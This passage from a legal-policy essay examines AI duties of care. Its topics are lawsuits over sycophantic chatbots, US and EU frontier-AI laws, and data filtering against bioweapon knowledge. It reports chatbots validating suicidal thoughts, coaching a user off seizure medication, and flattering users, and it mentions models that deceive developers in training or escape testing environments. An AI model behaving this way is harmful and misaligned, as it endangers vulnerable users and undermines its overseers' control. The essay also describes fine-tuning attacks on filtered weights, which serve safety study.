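"Behaviour" describes the episode better. People can recognise sycophancy, a test can measure it, and a developer can reduce it, even though nobody can point to the part of the model that contains it. A duty that covered behaviour would also make reasonable care easier to judge. The question would be whether OpenAI should have tested for a tendency that it had already discussed and that its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models' behaviour, discouraged. Under the Hand formula, the cost of one more evaluation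 is very small for a model that hundreds of millions of people are about to use. The harm is less certain, since the update was live for only a few days and no one has published a reliable estimate of the injuries it caused.

### How the plaintiffs plead it

Families who sue chatbot companies have mostly relied on product liability, which requires them to describe a trained behaviour as a product defect. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* found nearly identical claims in two such suits, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

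Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or famous personalities. In her complaint, she objected to ordinary features, such as weak age checks, and to the chatbots' human-like manner, which she said had led her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship.

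In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead, including claims against Google over its role in developing Character.AI, as ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported. Conway treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury considered the case.

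Conway's line works well for a missing age check. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that tells a boy it loves him, because the alleged defect is what the chatbot says. A plaintiff can argue that the defect is the tendency to say such things to any lonely child, and that the sentences are only evidence of it. The company can reply that a tendency to express affection still concerns what the product expresses. The settlement left this dispute unresolved.

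Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with GPT-4o. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, and negligence. According to Courthouse News, the family claims that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated Adam's most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI had loosened its written rules on conversations about self-harm before he died, a decision that is easier to trace than an effect of reward signals.

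Adam died about two weeks before the April update, so he used an earlier version of GPT-4o, quite possibly the one OpenAI later restored because its answers were more balanced. A rollback therefore shows that the older version is less sycophantic than the newer one, but not that it is safe for a suicidal teenager.

As an alternative design, the Raines point to technology that OpenAI already used to block requests for copyrighted material. They say the company chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is good evidence that a block was feasible. But working out what a distressed person means is harder than recognising a request for song lyrics, and a crude block could cut off someone who is asking for help.

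The same argument appears in a newer lawsuit about medical advice. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents allege that GPT-4o had given her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. Her parents argue that medication advice should have had the same hard limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app the day after she died.

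### The attack on shortened testing

The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model in May 2024, a day before a Google event. It further objects that OpenAI tested answers to isolated messages, although the danger in Adam's case had built up over long conversations. OpenAI conceded part of the second point on the day the Raines sued, when it wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

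The allegation of rushed testing matters in negligence, where the jury judges what the company did. Strict liability concerns only the product, and rushed testing is not a product defect, because a model tested for a week could have the same weights as one tested for six months. The Raines therefore have to plead both theories to cover the model's behaviour and the process that failed to catch it, whereas a statutory duty could cover testing directly.

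In its defence, OpenAI blames Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The claim of unforeseeable use looks weak for suicidal conversations in general, since OpenAI said in its review of the sycophancy episode that it tested answers about suicide before launches. The claim may be stronger for the exact way a particular user got around the safeguards. As with Mythos Preview's hacking skill, the result depends on how specific the foresight has to be.

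### Rulings and trials so far

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. They were still pending on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared. A father quoted there said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT. Evidence like this documents the model's output, but the lawyers still have to connect that output to something the company designed.

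Other rulings have been procedural. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed two suits over the same murder-suicide in Connecticut to proceed in parallel. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he described one of the disputed issues as whether the model encourages delusions and paranoia instead of guarding against them. That describes a propensity, and Seeborg did not need to name a component. In Florida, families of people killed or wounded in a university shooting have sued over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. One complaint says the chatbot failed to connect the dots or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, so the alleged defect is an ability the model lacked. OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss these claims because established law does not recognise them, according to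 Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

State attorneys general have relied on consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. Florida had sued in June. The October complaints cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. But the states' main claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so they could win without proving that either trait is a defect.

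The remedies that the eight states want are closer to ordinary features. The Centrum.cz news report *ChatGPT radil teenagerům, jak si ublížit, a jeden z nich zemřel*, published in Czech, lists effective age checks, parental controls by default and a protocol that makes the chatbot recognise signs of suicidal thinking, interrupt the conversation and direct the user to help. An inspector could check the first two quickly. The crisis protocol is more demanding because it depends on how well the model or filter recognises the signs.

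### How bills name the unit

Senator Blackburn's discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026, contains KOSA's duty over design features and a separate chatbot duty that protects users of any age. KOSA's duty applies to design features, whereas a chatbot developer would have to "exercise reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" of the chatbot to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users. These quotations appear in *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, published by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that opposes the draft.

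This wording would cover the April 2025 episode without anyone having to identify a component that caused it. "Development" includes the choice of reward signals, and "operation" includes the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the duty as covering harm tied to how the system is designed to operate. If the text contains such a limit, a company could argue it never designed its model to flatter anyone. An earlier version of the outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office also required regular risk assessments, which the outline published with the draft does not mention.

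The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the chatbot duty. A separate title of the bill lets injured people sue over defective AI systems. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), they would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the system's design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception would help plaintiffs who can show that a chatbot behaves terribly but lack access to the training records needed to work out how to fix it.

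The House took a narrower approach in its KIDS Act, which includes a chatbot bill called the SAFE BOTS Act. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI system, give them crisis contacts when they bring up suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. It would also bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. According to the Congressional Research Service, these requirements apply under the same "should have known" standard as the House version of KOSA. The rules are easy to check, but a developer could follow all of them and still release a model as sycophantic as the April update.

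California came close to regulating companion chatbots by capability. AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot combined a feature (memory of earlier conversations) with a trained behaviour (asking unprompted emotional questions).

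Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He supported its aims but thought that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using conversational AI. The wording gave him good reason for concern, because a language model can produce almost any kind of text under some prompt. A company could therefore hardly ever show that its chatbot was incapable of encouraging self-harm. A court might have read "foreseeably" as limiting the test to what a chatbot would do in ordinary use, but a company that relied on that reading would have risked its business.

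On the same day, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival California ballot measures on children and chatbots into one proposal.

Two model laws by advocacy groups go further than SB 243 while avoiding AB 1064's test of capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) declares that a covered chatbot is a product and requires a safety evaluation before deployment. It also bars companies from exploiting a minor's emotional state to drive engagement, and meeting industry norms does not by itself prove that they took care. The model law from Public Citizen, a consumer group, restricts "human-like AI features" for minors, including "companionship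 nudging", which means prompting the user to come back for emotional support. The law classes this as a feature, but the prompt could come from a scheduled notification or from the model's own closing words. The rule covers both because it defines the conduct by its content.

### Objections and replies

ITIF says the Blackburn duty is vague and would expose developers to "a minefield of litigation", drawing money away from safety work. *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, also calls the duty vague. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) replies that what counts as reasonable depends on the company, so courts would be unlikely to hold a start-up to the same standard as a giant. She works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation.

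Her answer addresses the burden on small firms better than it addresses the vagueness. A start-up would still not know in advance which harms and behaviours the duty covers, and courts have seldom dealt with flattery in ordinary negligence cases. KOSA at least lists the harms it covers. A chatbot duty could do the same and also name a few behaviours for the developer to test, such as encouraging self-harm or discouraging a child from seeking help. That would remove much of the uncertainty, but it would miss behaviours that nobody has thought of yet.

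Critics also expect companies to remove too much. ITIF points out that young people use AI companions for schoolwork, to practise social skills and to find support without judgment, and argues that the draft's separate ban on companions for minors would end these uses. The concern applies to the duty as well, because a nervous developer could train its model to change the subject whenever a teenager sounds sad. It is less convincing for sycophancy, because the less flattering chatbot in Myra Cheng's experiment still discussed the user's problem, and the company mostly lost some of the user's enthusiasm.

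The First Amendment objection to KOSA also applies to chatbot rules, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own model, not from users. That weakens the company's claim to protection under Section 230, though ITIF says it is unclear how the statute applies to AI-generated content. It may strengthen the free-speech claim, because a rule about how a chatbot talks to a sad teenager looks more like a rule about speech than a limit on autoplay does. Conway's early ruling is the main guidance, but it did not settle the free-speech question.

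Nonnecke argues that safety rules did not destroy the car and toy industries, and that safety ratings led carmakers to compete on safety. The comparison is fair where tests can be standardised, as crash tests can. Sycophancy is harder to rate, since a chatbot may behave well in a short test and badly in the third month of a conversation.

Industry groups object most strongly to liability without fault. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposes a state bill, HB5044, that would make chatbot providers liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care. It would accept liability for providers that fail "to exercise reasonable care in design, testing and disclosure". That standard is close to the duty in Blackburn's draft, and it covers testing, which a duty over design features leaves out.

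## What a frontier AI duty can attach to: model, deployed system, developer or use

Users of the flattering version of GPT-4o had not asked for flattery, but the most serious risks of frontier models usually begin when someone with a harmful project asks for help from a model skilled enough to give it. The usual example is help in making a pathogen, and applying KOSA's clause to that example shows which of the clause's words a drafter could keep.

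### A pathogen skill in KOSA's clause

Suppose a legislature changed only the parties and the harm, so that a frontier developer owed reasonable care "in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent mass casualties. A developer then trains a general model on a large body of scientific text, and the model turns out to be better than most specialists at working out why virology experiments fail.

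The U.S. Senate text counts a component as a design feature only if it increases minors' use, and the virology skill meets neither part of that definition. Nobody built the skill as a component, and it barely affects how much people use the model, because few users have virology experiments to discuss. Skill at homework would increase use far more. With weapons, the amount of use is unrelated to the harm, so the clause would cover popular skills and miss the dangerous one. Deleting the reference to use would not be enough, because an enforcer would still have to find a component, and the nearest candidates are the whole set of weights and the whole training run.

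KOSA's exception for requested content would be a bigger problem in a frontier AI duty. A person who wants help with a pathogen asks for it, so the exception would cover nearly every case the duty was written for. The exception makes sense in KOSA because the person who asks is also the person at risk, whereas someone who asks for help with a weapon endangers other people. A frontier duty needs a rule that a user's request does not excuse the developer.

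Foreseeability is also a problem. A platform that turns on autoplay can see how viewing time changes, but a developer may not learn of the virology skill until somebody tests for it. Users may also get the model to do more after release, with better prompts or tools. Section 102 requires no tests, so a developer that never tested could say it foresaw only a general possibility. Legislators can fix much of this by naming the capability in the statute, as KOSA names its harms, because no developer could then plausibly claim surprise.

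Finally, the same skill is useful in legitimate work, because vaccine researchers also have failed experiments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model certain never to assist a bioterrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. A platform that turns off autoplay loses some viewing time, whereas removing virology from a model would hinder medical research to some degree. Whether developers can remove it at all depends on the training methods available. Under the Hand formula, the loss to research counts as part of the burden, B, and could make removal an unreasonable precaution even against a serious danger. Checking who is asking for help may be much less burdensome.

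Other parts of the clause apply well to frontier AI. "Creation" can cover training, including the choice of data and rewards, and "implementation" can cover later decisions about tools, filters and access. "Contributing factor" can cover misuse by other people, as it does in KOSA for drug sales. In ordinary negligence law too, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with another person's misconduct (Restatement (Third), section 19). The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* was in a similar position when others mishandled the moorings.

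Contribution is a very loose test when the model supplies knowledge, though. In some sense, a library or a search engine contributes to a poisoner's project. A frontier duty therefore needs some measure of how much the model added to what the person could have done without it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk, and would compare a new model with existing models and with tools that do not use AI.

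### The model as the unit

The trigger of a duty, which determines who the law covers, is easy to confuse with its unit, which determines what those covered must take care over. A law can cover companies based on computing power but regulate something else, such as how they vet their staff.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early case for regulating models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such models need special rules because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread when other people steal a model, copy it or build an equivalent. They proposed safety standards that include risk assessment before deployment, along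 with registration and reporting requirements and possibly licences.

Their reasons still support a duty that applies before release. The virology skill is in the weights, so it goes wherever the weights go, and the developer is the only party who can test for it before anyone else has access. One careful test by the developer also saves thousands of customers from running their own, which most couldn't do.

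The harder problem is deciding which models count. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) found wide agreement that the law should recognise a category of the most advanced systems, but the names and definitions differed. Most proposals have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons. Compute correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model, regulators can measure and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers without further drafting.

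California came close to enacting a duty of care on this basis in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a developer deployed a model in high-risk settings.

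OpenAI's o1 models gave the critics a good example at about the same time. They used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and did much better in mathematics and coding than earlier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line. Such models also do better with more time to think, so their ability depends partly on how much computing power is used to run them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators stand to lose a way of predicting what the next model will be able to do. As long as progress came mainly from scale, they could make rough predictions by tracking who was buying scarce chips and energy.

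Counting training operations has also become difficult. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Without the practice problems it is 9 × 10^25, which is below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other questions, including how to treat failed runs or a new model that uses an efficient design discovered by a regulated model. They think these questions can be answered, but each state could answer them differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay under the threshold.

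A fair reply is that compute was only meant to be a filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide what precautions a model needs. This argument holds up fairly well against the o1 example if the threshold is low enough, since catching a few harmless models only means some extra testing. But the filter would still miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

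Legislators could instead name dangerous capabilities in the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan resist this because the nature of these properties is contested, especially with deception, and because they often arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also worry that developers would avoid looking for a property if finding it brought them under the law.

The first reason is weaker than it was in July 2025, at least for computer security. Carlini and colleagues have since rerun the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, leaving little room to dispute that the skill has grown. The first reason is still strong for deception. The second reason holds only if the capability itself triggers the duty. If spending or training scale brings a developer under the law, and the law then requires tests for the capability, refusing to test is a breach. A developer could still test half-heartedly,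 which is a difficulty for any evaluation duty.

### The deployed system and its uses

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise of rules that attach to models more directly. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing. A phishing email may only remind the recipient of a deadline and ask them to open a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model can therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make a similar argument about disinformation, because an adversary can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading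 posts had about fifty times the effect of false ones.

They therefore want defences mostly at the target of an attack, such as email scanners and blocklists of malicious addresses. Where the developer or another company hosts the model, they also want that company to monitor accounts and report misuse. An investigator who looks at hundreds of queries from one account, perhaps after an attack, has far more evidence than a model that must judge one query at a time. This is a good argument for attaching the duty to the deployed system, which includes the account records, the filters and the power to suspend a user, but a weaker one for regulating only the people who use the model.

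Their argument also has a limit, which they concede in a note added later. They had listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception, a kind of output that is harmful in itself. They then accepted that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented, so it can refuse such images reliably only by refusing all nudes. Many developers do this and consider it worthwhile. The issue is therefore how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd, but refusing detailed help with making a virus more transmissible would inconvenience a small group of specialists, and a developer could give them access after checking who they are.

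The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) reached a similar view in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, published soon after the essay. He thinks that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. This is a useful warning to a drafter who wants to attach every duty to the same unit, even if it sounds like a truism.

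Some of the essay's factual premises are also weaker now than in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote then that the hard parts of making a bioweapon were in the laboratory, while the information was readily available online. That may still be largely true, but models have become better at troubleshooting laboratory work, as even Meta's coding model showed on its virology test. Their finding that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection was about the models of that time and cannot be applied to a model with the skills of Mythos Preview.

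When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run their own deployed system, and most of these operators have no compliance department. A duty over the deployed system then has nobody useful to bind, unless it also covers the decision to publish the weights.

Rules that apply only to uses can be surprisingly burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to services or jobs. Because it defined "decision" very broadly, a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which helps determine who sees the ad. Texas instead enacted a narrower law in June 2025, HB 149, which mostly forbids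 developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to cause specified harms. An intent test is much less burdensome, but it does not cover capabilities that the developer never intended.

Use rules also assume a user who does something wrong, but some of the most worrying risks involve no such user. A model that deceives its developer in training, or breaks out of a test environment, does so before any customer has used it. Even commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, mentions recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their testing environments, and describes the resulting risks as very much real.

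### The developer as the unit

Ball, who has since advised the White House on AI policy, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose regulating the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could use spending on compute instead, or combine the two.

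A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the tablet doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory. A sound financial product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. Frontier AI looks more like banking in this respect, since the developer keeps changing the model, the software around it and the monitoring.

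The approach covers several dangers that a duty over models would miss:

- A developer guards an important algorithm badly, and a foreign government steals it and trains a model of its own.
- Nobody vets new employees properly, and one of them sabotages an internal safety system.
- The company quietly abolishes the committee that was supposed to stop both.
- A highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge works alongside a weaker model that has some, and the pair can do what neither could do alone.

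An entity rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage models, and requiring a new report after each adjustment would be unworkable. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It would report sooner if it was about to make a decision likely to increase capabilities greatly.

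I would expect most lawyers to object first that companies will split themselves up to stay below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, as banking regulators do when they treat companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are perhaps only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

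Ball and Ramakrishnan's other, more serious concession is that if dangerous capabilities spread, companies well behind the frontier could offer or publish models that help people make weapons, and a billion-dollar threshold would miss those companies. They admit they have no very good answer and suggest strengthening society's defences. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

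A duty over a company's whole conduct is also hard to judge. It is in one respect the most traditional option, since negligence has always concerned what people do. But an enforcer acting before any injury would have to decide what a careful AI company looks like in general, and companies could try to satisfy the duty with paperwork, as supporters of the Senate's KOSA fear would happen under the House version. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, would have a self-regulatory organisation write binding rules for all frontier developers, under a supervising agency and with appeals to the federal courts. Those rules could define careful conduct in more detail, though the organisation's members would have an interest in keeping them mild.

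### What enacted laws have chosen

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates uses and models in separate parts. It classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

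The Act therefore uses compute as a filter for a capability test, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. Under Recital 111, the total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which settles one of the counting questions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, notes that the Commission can amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The Center wants Congress to have a federal standards body write a similarly adjustable definition, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks.

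Under a relative definition, a model can stop counting as frontier when newer models surpass it, even though being surpassed does not make its virology skill less dangerous. The fixed compute presumption reduces this problem, and the older model does add less risk once better models are widely available. But a drafter worried about pathogens should probably define the covered models by a fixed level of skill, not by comparison with other models.

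The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities include offensive cyber skills and help with weapons. Propensities include lawlessness and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. Affordances are features of the model's situation, such as its access to tools, how it is released, human oversight and the number of users. The same virology skill can pose a larger risk in a model that anyone can download than in one that requires an identity check, and the Code has separate headings for the skill and the type of access.

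California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after his veto, sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition does not mention synthetic data, so the developer in the example above could still argue that it is below the threshold. Most of the heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

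SB 53 mainly regulates the developer's own safety programme. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. "Materially contribute" is a stricter version of KOSA's "contributing factor". The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a library or through a search engine.

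New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a duty of care. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments, which dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, and a drafter should compare its scope clause with those of the New York and California laws.

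| Law | Unit: what the developer must take care over | Trigger: what brings it under the law | Main required acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | The model and the risks that come from its high-impact capabilities | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
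| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Capabilities, propensities and affordances together | Signing the Code as the provider of a model with systemic risk | Adopt a safety framework, analyse the sources of risk, report to the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The developer's management of catastrophic risk | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and on safety incidents |
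| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's management of catastrophic risk | Close to California's | Publish and follow a framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Before California combined a model-based trigger with rules about the developer's conduct, Ball and Ramakrishnan had called that combination a possible intermediate step and warned that it would keep the weaknesses of counting compute. A more important gap for a duty of care is that both American laws require a large developer to follow its own plan, so a developer that writes a modest plan and keeps to it has largely complied, even if a reasonable company would have done more. The AI Act goes further by requiring the developer to mitigate the risks.

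### Matching the unit to the harm

The Hand formula helps show why a duty often needs to attach to more than one unit. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year there is a 2% chance that a capable group seriously tries to use a particular model for an attack, a 5% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that the model's help is then what makes the attack succeed. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, so with a loss of $10 billion the expected harm is $1 million. If the developer publishes the weights, the safeguards offer little protection. Raising the chance of getting past them to 100% increases the expected harm to $20 million.

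Because the model is equally capable in both cases, a duty based only on capability would treat the two releases alike. A duty based only on the deployed system might not begin until the developer had decided to publish. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, the law should therefore use capability to decide when extra care is due, and the safeguards and form of release to decide whether the developer took enough care.

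Duties on whoever hosts the model, with no special rule for training, make sense for everyday misuse such as phishing, spam and most disinformation. The model adds little that a drafter could single out, and scanners, account monitoring and existing fraud law protect victims better. The duty for decisions about loans or jobs belongs with the bank or employer that makes them, because it knows the applicant and the purpose. An enforcer would learn more about flattery and encouragement of self-harm by testing the deployed chatbot, with its system prompt and memory, than by testing the bare model, because users encounter these behaviours in the deployed system.

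A duty should attach to the developer itself to cover theft of weights, sabotage by employees and accidents with models the company uses internally. No customer is involved, and the danger may come from a badly secured server or an agent with too many permissions. The model's capabilities still matter, because poor security around a harmless model mostly harms the company itself.

If a duty attaches to both the model and the deployed system, drafters have to say who is responsible for each. A hospital that connects a model to its records controls the connection but cannot test the model for hidden skills, while the developer can run those tests but may never learn what the hospital connected. Customers also modify models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third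 of the original training compute. This threshold is clear, but further training can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute.

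## Turning the design duty into duties on training

A dangerous skill forms during training, so a duty of care that starts later can only contain it. A platform can switch off autoplay, but a developer has no similar switch for a skill during training. It can change inputs such as the text, computing power or rewards, but it sees the effect only in the finished model, and a clean comparison means training a second model. The closest equivalent is probably to leave a subject out of the training data.

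### Leaving dangerous text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well filtering training data works for biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). One model was trained on the unfiltered collection. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords about dangerous biology. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A weaker version used a classifier, a small separate model that judges a document by its meaning, to restore some of the flagged documents used late in training. The filter with the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

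The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the public version right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format that did not show the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading stayed about the same.

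O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models as someone who had downloaded the weights might, by training them further on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. This took some 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models held up well for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much further training as the best existing methods could withstand. But they could still use dangerous text given to them, and also answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could recover some of what the filter removed, although a person with the same tool could find it without the model.

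*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document, and the researchers trained pairs of models, one with the flagged documents and one without. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because guessing alone gives 25%, and the filter removed a third of the margin above that. The arithmetic is right, but a judge given the 33% figure should also be told that the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. The filter caused no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or general science. The researchers did not test whether further training would restore the harmful knowledge.

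They also added a second check by a much larger model, which had been the best at sorting the artificial documents they used for practice. That model performed worse on real documents, and the trained model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly. A developer can therefore filter carefully to no effect, and will only discover this by testing the trained model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which weakens the objection that filtering works only in small experiments, though 1.8 billion weights is still tiny by frontier standards.

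The main drawback of filtering training data is that the model can get worse at neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive filter mostly damages performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer could give trusted users a version connected to a database of the filtered material.

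### Removing knowledge afterwards

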